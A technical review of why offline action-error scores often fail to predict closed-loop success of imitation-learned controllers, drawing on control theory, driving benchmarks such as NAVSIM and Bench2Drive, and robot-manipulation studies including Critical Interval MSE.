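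The construction uses two plants, each with two state variables. The plants look identical in the critical demonstrations, which vary only the second variable. To imitate the expert, the learner must copy its response to the second variable, but this cancels the interaction between the variables that kept the first plant stable. For one choice of constants, the first variable is then multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in one plant and −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the learner's response to that variable. The logs contain no information about a. The two factors differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives both factors a magnitude of about 1.19, so any small error in the first variable grows by about 19% per step.

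A controller that did nothing would keep both plants stable, but it would imitate the expert poorly. In the paper's simulations, random actions performed better than all the learned policies. As training continued, ordinary imitation learning performed worse in operation even though its validation loss fell.

If the plant is unstable without control, small action errors can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps, or about 1,000 after ten steps. No type of policy avoids this, though the proof requires a plant with enough state variables. Plain imitation keeps the growth linear in H when the training data includes expert trajectories that spread widely enough around their usual course.

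*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves a similar result for a model of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The cloned controller can match the expert arbitrarily closely on the recorded states and still add a slight bias to a wave absent from those states. That wave then grows exponentially, but with DAgger-style data collection the growth is only polynomial.

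### What action chunks change

A robot policy that outputs action chunks usually executes several actions before it uses a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual argument that long chunks leave errors fewer chances to compound because the policy makes fewer decisions.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the plant is stable without feedback, because the deviation then shrinks while the chunk runs. If the plant halves a deviation at every step, less than half a percent of it remains after an eight-step chunk, whereas the one-line plant would multiply it by 4.3.

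Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet the condition because the policy only commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. For other systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this method never puts the learned policy in control during data collection. In a simulated running task, it worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds.

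In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the stability condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many points in each task, he added a small error to one action and measured how the robot's path diverged from an undisturbed run. For most tasks, the error's size matched the trained policy's action error on held-out demonstrations. He measured the divergence both with the remaining actions fixed and with the policy choosing a new action at every step.

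With the actions fixed, the deviation clearly grew more often than it clearly shrank, though at most points the change was too small or uncertain to classify. Growth was typically modest, with median rates equivalent to an increase of about 24 to 50% over 24 steps for three of the tasks with human demonstrations. Letting the policy react rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show how to recover from such errors, so Goyal suggests training on disturbed states.

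Chunks may also help for a reason unrelated to compounding errors. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies that reacted at every step failed almost completely on tasks where chunked policies succeeded. Randomly delaying the step-by-step policies' observations restored much of their performance, which compounding errors do not fully explain. Human demonstrators often act on what they did a moment ago, and a policy that receives only the current state can't reproduce that. Removing this dependence on history from the data narrowed the gap.

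### Neighboring checkpoints

Training produces saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and engineers commonly pick the one with the lowest validation loss. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that this can be close to picking at random. They trained networks to imitate an expert policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, over episodes of 1,000 steps. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the closed-loop reward swung widely, even between versions one training update apart.

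Block and colleagues had made the imitation problem as easy as they could. The simulator and the expert were deterministic, the imitator could use the same type of network as the expert, and there were 1,000 expert episodes. Fresh expert data at every training step did not stop the swings, nor did larger networks or standard regularization. They traced the swings to the random choice of examples for each update, which slightly shifts the network's weights. Feedback then amplifies the effect of this shift over the episode.

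The same happens with the one-line plant near its stability limit. A gain of 0.21 multiplies a deviation by 0.99 at each step, and a gain of 0.19 multiplies it by 1.01. Their MSEs on the log are similar, at 0.071 and 0.092. After 1,000 steps, the first gain has reduced an initial deviation to almost nothing, while the second has multiplied it by about 21,000.

Larger batches of examples and a faster reduction of the learning rate reduced the swings but slowed training. The remedy with the least overhead was a running average of the weights over recent updates, which worked across a wide range of networks and tasks. The experiments were all in simulation, but any process that approves one checkpoint and then deploys a slightly later one runs the same risk, so the check should test the exact weights that will run.

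### Copying the previous action

A policy can also score well by using a clue that is valid only while the expert is in control. de Haan and colleagues give the example of a driving policy whose camera images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions very well in the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to use the road ahead and drives well.

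The most common clue of this kind is the previous action. On the one-line plant, a policy that always repeats the last action has an MSE of only 0.132, lower than candidate A's 0.144, because successive logged states have a correlation of 0.85. In closed loop its output never changes, so if it starts at zero it stays at zero, and the first disturbance grows by 20% per step. The policy's MSE falls from 30% of the action variance when successive actions have a correlation of 0.85 to 2% when the correlation is 0.99, as it may be in a log with a high sampling rate.

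To test whether networks learn this, de Haan and colleagues trained policies on several simulated tasks and games with the previous action added to the input. For comparison, they trained others with random noise in its place or, in the games, with the original images. All the policies reached almost zero validation error, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well in closed loop as the others, or failed. In Pong, they scored lower despite having a lower validation loss.

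The network can infer the previous action from past observations, even when that action isn't a separate input. De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's recent path. The policy with the path predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

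Logs alone generally can't show which inputs cause the expert's actions. de Haan and colleagues therefore train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert about selected states or by running the policies. Their method took far fewer expert queries than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's starting state instead of querying an expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer the network toward relevant parts of the image.

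Before any trial, an engineer can at least check whether the policy copies the previous action by testing how sensitive its output is to that input. The engineer can also compute the action error separately for the moments when the expert started or stopped something, since those are the moments when a copying policy is wrong.

### Similar in open loop, different in closed loop

Control engineers knew long before machine learning that open-loop comparisons can mislead. Åström and Murray give two examples in *Robust Performance*, a chapter of their textbook on feedback. Both compare two plants under the same controller. In the usual notation of control engineering, the first pair is

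P1 = 100 / (s + 1) and P2 = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025 s + 1)²)

Given a constant input of 1, the output of system P1 rises toward 100 over a few seconds. System P2 has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, but its curve looks almost identical on a plot. When a controller feeds back the output by setting the input to the difference between the target and the output, P1 settles quickly, while P2 oscillates more and more widely.

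The second pair is 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1). With a constant input, the first levels off and the second grows without limit, so they look very different in an open-loop comparison. With the same feedback, both settle in almost the same way, because the controller's correction is much stronger than the difference between them.

The Vinnicombe metric measures how different two plants are under feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1. Åström and Murray calculate 0.98 for the pair that looks the same in open loop and 0.02 for the pair that looks different. Vinnicombe recommended staying below a third. (The software documentation JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through the same examples and gets 0.89 for the first pair.)

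A lag has the same effect on the loop whether it is in the plant or in the controller, so a policy that took 50 milliseconds to compute each action would destabilize P1 under this feedback. Stability also depends on the strength of the feedback. According to JuliaControl, reducing the controller's gain from 1 to 0.2 makes the loop with P2 stable by a comfortable margin.

### Stability margin

The *stability margin* is how much the plant or the controller can change before the loop becomes unstable. *Robust Performance* defines it as the shortest distance between the curve of the loop's response at each frequency and the critical point, where an oscillation would sustain itself. Changes that move the curve toward this point are dangerous, while much larger changes in other directions are harmless. The one-line plant has the same asymmetry. The old controller's gain can fall by only 43% before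 the loop becomes unstable, but it can increase more than sixfold.

Some feedback loops have wide stability margins. Åström and Murray design a cruise controller for a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear at 25 meters per second. They simulate it on a hill with masses up to 2,000 kg, three gears and speeds from 10 to 40 meters per second. Across these conditions, the largest speed error ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 meters per second. Even at the most sensitive frequency, the car's response could differ from the model by up to 87% without making the loop unstable.

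On such a system, action error on a log is a much better guide. If the one-line plant's factor is 0.5 instead of 1.2 and the logging controller applies u = −0.1 x, two candidates that each differ from it by 0.2 x, as A and B did, give factors of 0.2 and 0.6. The standard deviation of x is 1.09 with the old controller, 1.02 with the first candidate and 1.25 with the second, so the second does little damage even though it pushes x in the wrong direction.

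*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives a general bound for the case where the loop with the candidate policy is stable and multiplies deviations by a factor ρ < 1 at each step. The extra cost is then at most a constant times the action error on the expert's states, and the constant grows with 1/(1 − ρ). In a one-variable plant, a constant action error of 0.1 eventually shifts the state by 0.25 if ρ is 0.6, by 0.67 if ρ is 0.85 and by 10 if ρ is 0.99.

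The condition applies to the loop with the candidate controller in it, and an action-error score can't establish that it holds. Nor is it enough for the plant to be stable by itself or under the old controller, since both were true in the paper's exponential examples. For robots, the loop also includes the low-level controller. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyzes how that controller's gain affects the growth of imitation errors.

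Engineers can sometimes build in a margin for action errors beforehand. Schoellig and colleagues describe policies that learn to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant at every step and can be too slow to run directly. If the original controller is designed to tolerate action errors up to a certain size, a learned copy will keep the plant within its limits as long as its errors stay within that size at every state the plant may reach. A low average error on the log does not show that they do.

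## Open-loop scores and closed-loop results in driving

Driving researchers have done more than most to test whether an offline score predicts closed-loop performance. They give a set of policies the same offline test, let each one drive, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. Some use Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the results fit a straight line, and others use Spearman's, which compares only the rankings. Nearly all the driving takes place in simulators, so most of these studies don't show how well offline scores predict performance on real roads.

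### Steering error and simulated driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The networks differed in settings such as depth, loss function and amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours). The offline test measured steering error on recordings of an automated expert. In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on. The network only steered, while the automated expert set the throttle and brake.

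Mean squared steering error had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed. For mean absolute error, the figure was 0.61. The best metric, at 0.65, classified each steering angle as left, straight or right and counted how often the network got the class wrong. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not strengthen the correlation, although a steering mistake takes a fast car further off course. These figures exclude the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. Including them would probably raise the correlations, because a broken network is easy to tell from a working one.

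Improving the validation data raised the correlation more than improving the formula did. The correlation of 0.39 came from a forward-facing camera on a car that the expert drove without steering disturbances. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included random steering disturbances, and reached 0.77 with two more cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. A side camera shows roughly what a car sees after it has turned off course, so these recordings partly test whether the network can recover.

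Two of the networks had similar average prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the network that crashed made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

Engineers often use an offline score to choose between versions of a policy. Codevilla and colleagues tested this on 12 choices, covering six design settings in two towns. The policy with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12. The policy whose error least often exceeded 10% of the expert's steering angle was the best driver in 10. Each test had 25 trips, so a single trip changes the success rate by four percentage points, and some of these results may be due to chance.

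The closed-loop measures were also only partly correlated with each other. The distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.44 with the average share of the route covered, so no offline score could have a correlation above 0.85 with both.

### Displacement error and the nuScenes shortcut

Many newer driving policies output a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the next few seconds, and a separate controller turns it into steering and throttle. The usual offline measure for a trajectory with T positions is the average displacement error:

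ADE = (1/T) × sum over t of the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at time t

The final displacement error uses only the last position.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier findings about displacement error. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that it had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real driving logs. The method that came first in the open-loop part of that year's nuPlan Challenge drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues then showed that a small network could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic.

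A planning network can score well by relying on the car's current motion, which usually predicts the next few seconds. This shortcut resembles the copycat problem. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), benchmarks based on nuScenes contain too many simple scenes, such as driving straight ahead.

A policy that never brakes can get a better open-loop score than one that brakes whenever the driver does. Suppose the first policy always predicts that the car will hold its current speed of 10 m/s, and its error is averaged over a three-second trajectory with a position every half second. In 98% of the logged moments the driver does hold that speed, and the policy is off by 0.1 m. In the other 2% the driver brakes at 3 m/s², and the policy is off by 5.7 m on average. Its average error over the whole log is only 0.21 m. The second policy brakes whenever the driver does but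 is off by 0.3 m throughout, so its score is worse.

### Harder routes and two small real cars

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested 82 policies on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Their main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions such as collisions and running red lights. The two best formulas from 2018 did worse here, with correlations with the driving score of 0.22 for the left-straight-right error and 0.56 for the relative error. The researchers suggest that the 2018 test was too simple, since it used an easy town and did not count infractions.

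They proposed an uncertainty-weighted error, which gives more weight to mistakes at moments when the policy is unsure. It works as follows:

1. run the network several times on the same logged moment, randomly switching off some of its units each time;
2. calculate the variance of its predictions;
3. multiply the prediction error by a power of that variance;
4. average over the log, and combine several such averages using tuned weights.

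This measure reached 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier one. Estimating the uncertainty from an ensemble of models instead raised the figure to 0.80.

The method may not need each policy's own uncertainty. When the researchers applied the uncertainty values from one fixed network to every policy, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that network had trained. The method may therefore work mainly by picking out the difficult moments in the log. Many of the 82 policies are also the same network at different stages of training or with some units switched off while driving, so they are less varied than 82 separate networks would be. The tuned weights still need to be tested on policies that were not used in the tuning.

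The study also used small real vehicles. Indoors, a robot car dealt with traffic lights and moving toys, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. Outdoors, a large radio-controlled car drove through a pedestrian plaza. There the uncertainty-weighted error best predicted success, but plain action error was a better predictor of the driving score.

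Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, found much stronger correlations on the same set of 36 routes. They put 16 object detectors into an otherwise identical driving system. A standard detection score had a correlation of 0.85 with the driving score and 0.91 with the number of collisions. But they calculated the detection scores on recordings of each system's own drives, so the test covered exactly the states that the system reached. A team that has not yet let its policy drive has no such recordings. Keeping the rest of the system fixed probably also strengthened the correlations.

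Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision, another detection score, raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. That weighting favors defensive systems, which cover less of the route.

### How NAVSIM scores a trajectory

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that judges a planned trajectory by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the human driver's path. The policy receives recorded sensor data and plans four seconds of driving. A program then moves a simulated car along the plan while all other road users follow their recorded paths. The score is

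score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time-to-collision, C measures comfort, and EP compares its progress with an estimate of the maximum safe progress. A safe, comfortable plan that achieves 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the same plan leaves the drivable area, it scores 0. A plan to stand still on a clear road can score 7/12, or 0.58, so the penalty for excessive caution is fairly mild.

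NAVSIM compares its score with closed-loop results on nuPlan for five types of planner. The score correlated more strongly with those results than nuPlan's older open-loop score did. NAVSIM is still an open-loop test, because the policy plans once and never observes the outcome of its plan.

NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, called pseudo-simulation, in which the policy plans again from synthetic sensor views that depend on what it did in the first stage (Yang, Wang et al., 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). This gives some information about recovery, but not about a long series of decisions. The new version also checks driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, and it waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule.

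### Comparing NAVSIM with Bench2Drive

Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 driving systems and found eight with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42.

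Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, with a p-value of 0.43. A useful error measure should have a strongly negative correlation. The correlation calculated from the seven pairs in their table is −0.14, but neither value differs reliably from zero.

The survey by Yang and colleagues lists three more systems with results on both benchmarks. The table below includes them, marked with an asterisk.

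| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| AutoVLA* | 89.1 | 78.8 | 58% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| DriveDPO* | 90.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
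| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| EvaDrive* | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40% |

Adding three systems, for a total of 11, lowers the rank correlation to 0.63, which shows how much a few extra points can change the result. The lower figure is not a better estimate, because Wang and colleagues excluded systems that used different configurations on the two benchmarks, and the three additions may include such systems.

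The effect on choosing a policy is larger. *Regret@1* is the performance lost by choosing the policy with the best offline score instead of the one that is truly best. Among the original eight, DriveSuprim ranks first on NAVSIM but SparseDriveV2 drives best, so the loss is 6 points. Among the 11, EvaDrive ranks first on NAVSIM, and the loss is 24 points.

SafeDrive is the main exception among the original eight. It ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because SafeDrive avoids collisions and road edges so cautiously that it loses points in closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time.

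The paper's own data raise two problems for this explanation. First, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), yet both beat it on Bench2Drive. Second, according to the paper, the protocol for these Bench2Drive results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Caution could still cause trouble in reactive traffic, for example if the car never enters a gap, but the published scores do not show that this happened. SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on every NAVSIM component that varies much, so no formula that rewards those components can rank it below them.

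Of the individual components, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score (0.83), and avoiding collisions had the lowest (0.45). All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little room to tell them apart, so the low correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant.

The correlation is very uncertain because it rests on only eight points, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated runs of one model can differ by about 5 points, which is larger than several of the gaps in the table. The systems also differ in sensors, network size and training data. The rank correlation is only 0.60 among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a team would most want help choosing between.

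### When the simulation outlasts the plan

NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving, but a real trip lasts much longer. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-second offline score with closed-loop runs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The correlation fell sharply once the run was longer than the plan. The comparison used only about five policies, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. But the NAVSIM researchers saw the same pattern on nuPlan, where shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation.

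Small errors have more time to compound in longer runs. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds. On a full route, the same planner might miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

The role of reactive traffic is less clear. In a recorded scene, other drivers don't react when the car cuts them off, which can make an aggressive plan look safe. Wang and colleagues consider this a basic limit of open-loop tests. On nuPlan, however, replacing the recorded traffic with simple reactive vehicles had little effect on the correlation. Those vehicles mainly follow the car ahead at a safe distance, so the result may not hold for more complicated interactions.

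Zhao and colleagues separate two causes of poor closed-loop results. The first is a change in sensor input. A policy trained on real camera images may fail on a simulator's rendered images before planning begins. To isolate this effect, they kept the car's states the same and changed only the images. Trajectory errors rose sharply. Adding a network that adjusted the policy's internal image features removed much of the increase. A policy that fails in a simulator might therefore do better with real cameras.

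The second cause is a mismatch of objectives. The policies learn to score complete four-second plans, but in closed loop the car follows only the first part of a plan before it plans again. The researchers had each policy choose among its candidate plans using either its own learned estimate or the simulator's true score. Choosing by the true score led to better driving, and the advantage grew once the run exceeded four seconds. Some of that advantage is built in, because the closed-loop driving score includes the same rules as the true score.

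### Scaling up one model family

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the best case for trusting offline scores. The researchers trained models of one design in several sizes and adapted them to drive a simulated car among replayed and learned road users. As the training compute C increased, offline loss fell, and closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve:

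failures = a C^b + K

Here b is negative, and K is the number of failures that would remain no matter how much compute the team used. If b were −0.3, ten times as much compute would halve the number of failures above K. The researchers conclude that offline performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They point out that the studies with less favorable results compared different models.

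*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that offline losses, simulated collisions and the share of goals reached all roughly follow power laws as the amount of training data grows.

Other work on scaling is less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), trajectory error closely followed a power law in the amount of data, with a correlation of −0.963 on logarithmic scales. Closed-loop results in a visual simulator did not keep improving in the same way, perhaps partly because the simulator's images were rendered. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that offline error falls predictably with more data, although the gains for turns began to level off after 8,192 hours of driving. Zhao and colleagues cite both studies to argue that offline scaling does not reliably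 carry over to closed loop.

Even where the overall trend holds, it may not help a team choose between two similar models. A scaling curve covers a wide range of compute or data, so the large differences dominate it. Neighboring checkpoints can perform very differently in closed loop, as in the walking experiments by Block and colleagues. Similarly, in the town Codevilla and colleagues used for training, their network with 5 hours of data had a slightly lower error than the one with 25 hours but completed 60% of its trips, compared with 76% for the other.

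Open-loop scores can also fail to predict closed-loop results within a model family when the training objective changes. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to an earlier system, DiffusionDrive. Zhao and colleagues report that the new version scores higher on NAVSIM, but its driving score in their simulator with reactive traffic was 31.9, compared with 45.3 for the original. They describe this kind of training as using open-loop scores as the reward. A policy can raise such a score by exploiting what the test leaves out, which makes the score a worse guide to driving. One pair of models cannot prove that this happened here, but the risk is serious enough that a team should not train on a score and then use the same score as a gate.

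### What a driving team can infer

A low score on a test like NAVSIM is a good reason to reject or fix a candidate before closed-loop tests. A clearly higher score is a reason to try one candidate before another. Displacement error alone is a much weaker basis for either decision, especially when the candidates use different designs.

Small differences in NAVSIM scores are almost no evidence that one system drives better than another. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, 14 of the 15 listed systems that build on large pretrained models score between 89.1 and 91.7. Two of them, EponaV2 and SpanVLA, differ by only 0.1 points, but on a harder set of scenes under the NAVSIM v2 rules, EponaV2 scores 52.0 and SpanVLA scores 40.1.

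A high score is also a poor guide to how often a policy will fail. SparseDriveV2 scores 92.0 on NAVSIM but completes 70% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. To estimate closed-loop failures from an offline score, a team needs to run several versions of its own policy, including some poor ones, through both offline and closed-loop tests and check how closely the results agree. It should repeat this after any change to the sensors, model design or training objective. The validation data should include off-course views, and the team should examine turns and braking separately from the overall average.

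The link between these test results and performance on real roads is still mostly untested. Yang and colleagues found a few reports of tests on real vehicles, but the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures differ too much for their results to be compared. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one score from real logs with one closed-loop test in reactive traffic. Good results on both would strengthen the case for a supervised trial, but the team could not use them to determine how often a full-size car would crash, which none of these studies measured.

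## Open-loop scores and real success in robot manipulation

Researchers who train robot arms usually score a policy by its error on held-out demonstrations, called validation error. Several groups have checked whether the policies with the lowest validation error are the ones that succeed at the task.

### Choosing a checkpoint

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic datasets, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks. They tested checkpoints at regular intervals, with 50 attempts each. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10 to 100% below that of the best checkpoint from the same run. The final checkpoint also fell short of the best by amounts in this range.

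Holding out 30% of the demonstrations for validation instead of 10% did not help. With the larger set, the best checkpoint on a task called Square (placing a square nut on a rod) succeeded 80.7% of the time, and the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On Transport, in which two arms hand over a hammer, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best success rate is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 40 noisy results, but far too little to explain these gaps. Validation loss was typically lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, and success kept rising long after that.

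Many recent policies, including diffusion policies, learn by removing noise from corrupted copies of the demonstrated actions. Their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, but the robot executes only the finished action, so the loss can rise without the actions getting worse. Cowling tracked two such models through training. Their held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the finished actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have meant up to 41% more action error. Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the real arm, so the study doesn't show that success followed action error during training.

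The best checkpoint also depends on how the team plans to use it. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured how often a simulated policy succeeds at least once in several attempts from the same starting position. Later checkpoints succeeded more often on average but lost some of the rare successes from difficult starting positions. An earlier checkpoint with similar average success did better after further training. Sun and colleagues select such a checkpoint offline by the spread of its action errors on held-out data instead of their average. For a first trial on a machine, success on a single attempt matters more than success in at least one of several.

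### Comparing different kinds of policy

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of predicting how six policies would perform on a real robot. One was the mean squared action error on validation episodes. The other was SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of the real tasks in which each policy acts in closed loop. The tasks were picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers.

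Averaged over the tasks, success in SIMPLER had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with real success, while validation error scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 is best. Three of the six policies were checkpoints of one model from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and the end, so the set should have been fairly easy to rank.

Li and colleagues also introduced the mean maximum rank violation, which penalizes serious ranking mistakes more than trivial ones. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success between that policy and any other that the score ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 30% and 28% of the time. A score that swaps the last two gets 0.013, and one that swaps the first two gets 0.33, although the rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases. In the study, validation error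 got 0.375 and SIMPLER got 0.056.

To build the simulator, the researchers tuned its motor settings until the simulated arm followed recorded motions, and they added real backgrounds and textures to its images. Other substitutes for real trials estimate a policy's return from logged data or run the policy inside a learned world model.

*AutoEval* (2025) also found only a weak relationship between validation error and real success for five general-purpose policies. The policies' ranking by error even depended on whether the actions were normalized. OpenVLA had a lower error than SuSIE on raw actions but a higher error on normalized ones. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study of a UR5 arm, a newer version of OpenVLA predicted actions more accurately than the original, yet every policy drifted or stalled when it controlled the arm.

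In Cowling's experiment, policies with lower action error tended to succeed less often. Among five sets of policies trained on 200 demonstrations each, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90. Cowling scored two of the models, SmolVLA and π0.5, over 50 steps, so their errors can be compared fairly. The errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

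Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. Once the arm started moving, the two models succeeded 71% and 73% of the time. Across all the SmolVLA policies, action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success after starting, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. Cowling suggests a separate offline check for this failure, still untested, which gives the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and measures whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

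### How Critical Interval MSE works

Open-loop error averaged over a whole demonstration mostly reflects steps where the exact motion hardly matters. A gripper carrying a bottle across a table can move high or low and still deliver it, so a good policy may differ a lot from the recorded path. The grasp takes up few of the steps, but a small error there can make it fail.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compute the error only in the decisive parts of each demonstration. An AI agent finds these parts by watching the video, without any examples from the task. It scans the whole recording, then inspects frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. Its instructions cover three kinds of critical interval:

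- deliberate contact, such as a grasp or a push, starting about 5 cm before the robot touches the object;
- precise positioning, starting about 10 cm from the target;
- visibly difficult or risky handling, such as moving through a narrow gap.

If the demonstrator tried the same step several times, the agent keeps only the last attempt. It leaves out long free movements, idle time and the retreat afterwards.

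The next step is to make the predictions resemble what the robot would execute. Successive action chunks overlap, and many robots average all the predictions for the same moment, a technique called temporal ensembling. Huang and colleagues do the same with predictions on the log:

action for time i = (1/H) × sum over h from 0 to H−1 of the action for time i predicted at time t − h

Here t is the current time and H is 8. If the robot joins its chunks differently, the validation should use the robot's method.

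Finally, the method allows small differences in timing. Dynamic time warping pairs predicted actions with recorded ones up to w steps earlier or later, keeping them in order, and uses the pairing with the smallest error. The simulated tasks use w = 1, so a policy that closes the gripper one step late receives little or no penalty.

The score, CI-MSE, is the median error over the selected frames. The researchers compare it with "raw MSE", which is the median error over all frames. If most frames show free movement, raw MSE depends almost entirely on the errors in those frames.

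### How well Critical Interval MSE ranked policies

Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies on 12 simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each task. CI-MSE had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for raw error. The best policy, with a success rate of 53.3%, also had the lowest CI-MSE. The policy with the lowest raw error succeeded 10.8% of the time. The difference between these success rates, 42.5 percentage points, is the regret@1 of choosing by raw error.

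That policy was one of five that differed only in the amount of training data:

| Share of training data | Success rate | Rank by raw error (1 = lowest error) | Rank by CI-MSE (1 = lowest error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 1 | 5 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 17.5% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 20.0% | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 5 | 4 |

Raw error ranks these policies almost exactly backward. Its correlation with success is +0.90, compared with −0.70 for CI-MSE. The order of the last four policies is uncertain, because with 240 attempts the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. But the policy with the least data is clearly the worst, and raw error ranks it first while CI-MSE ranks it last.

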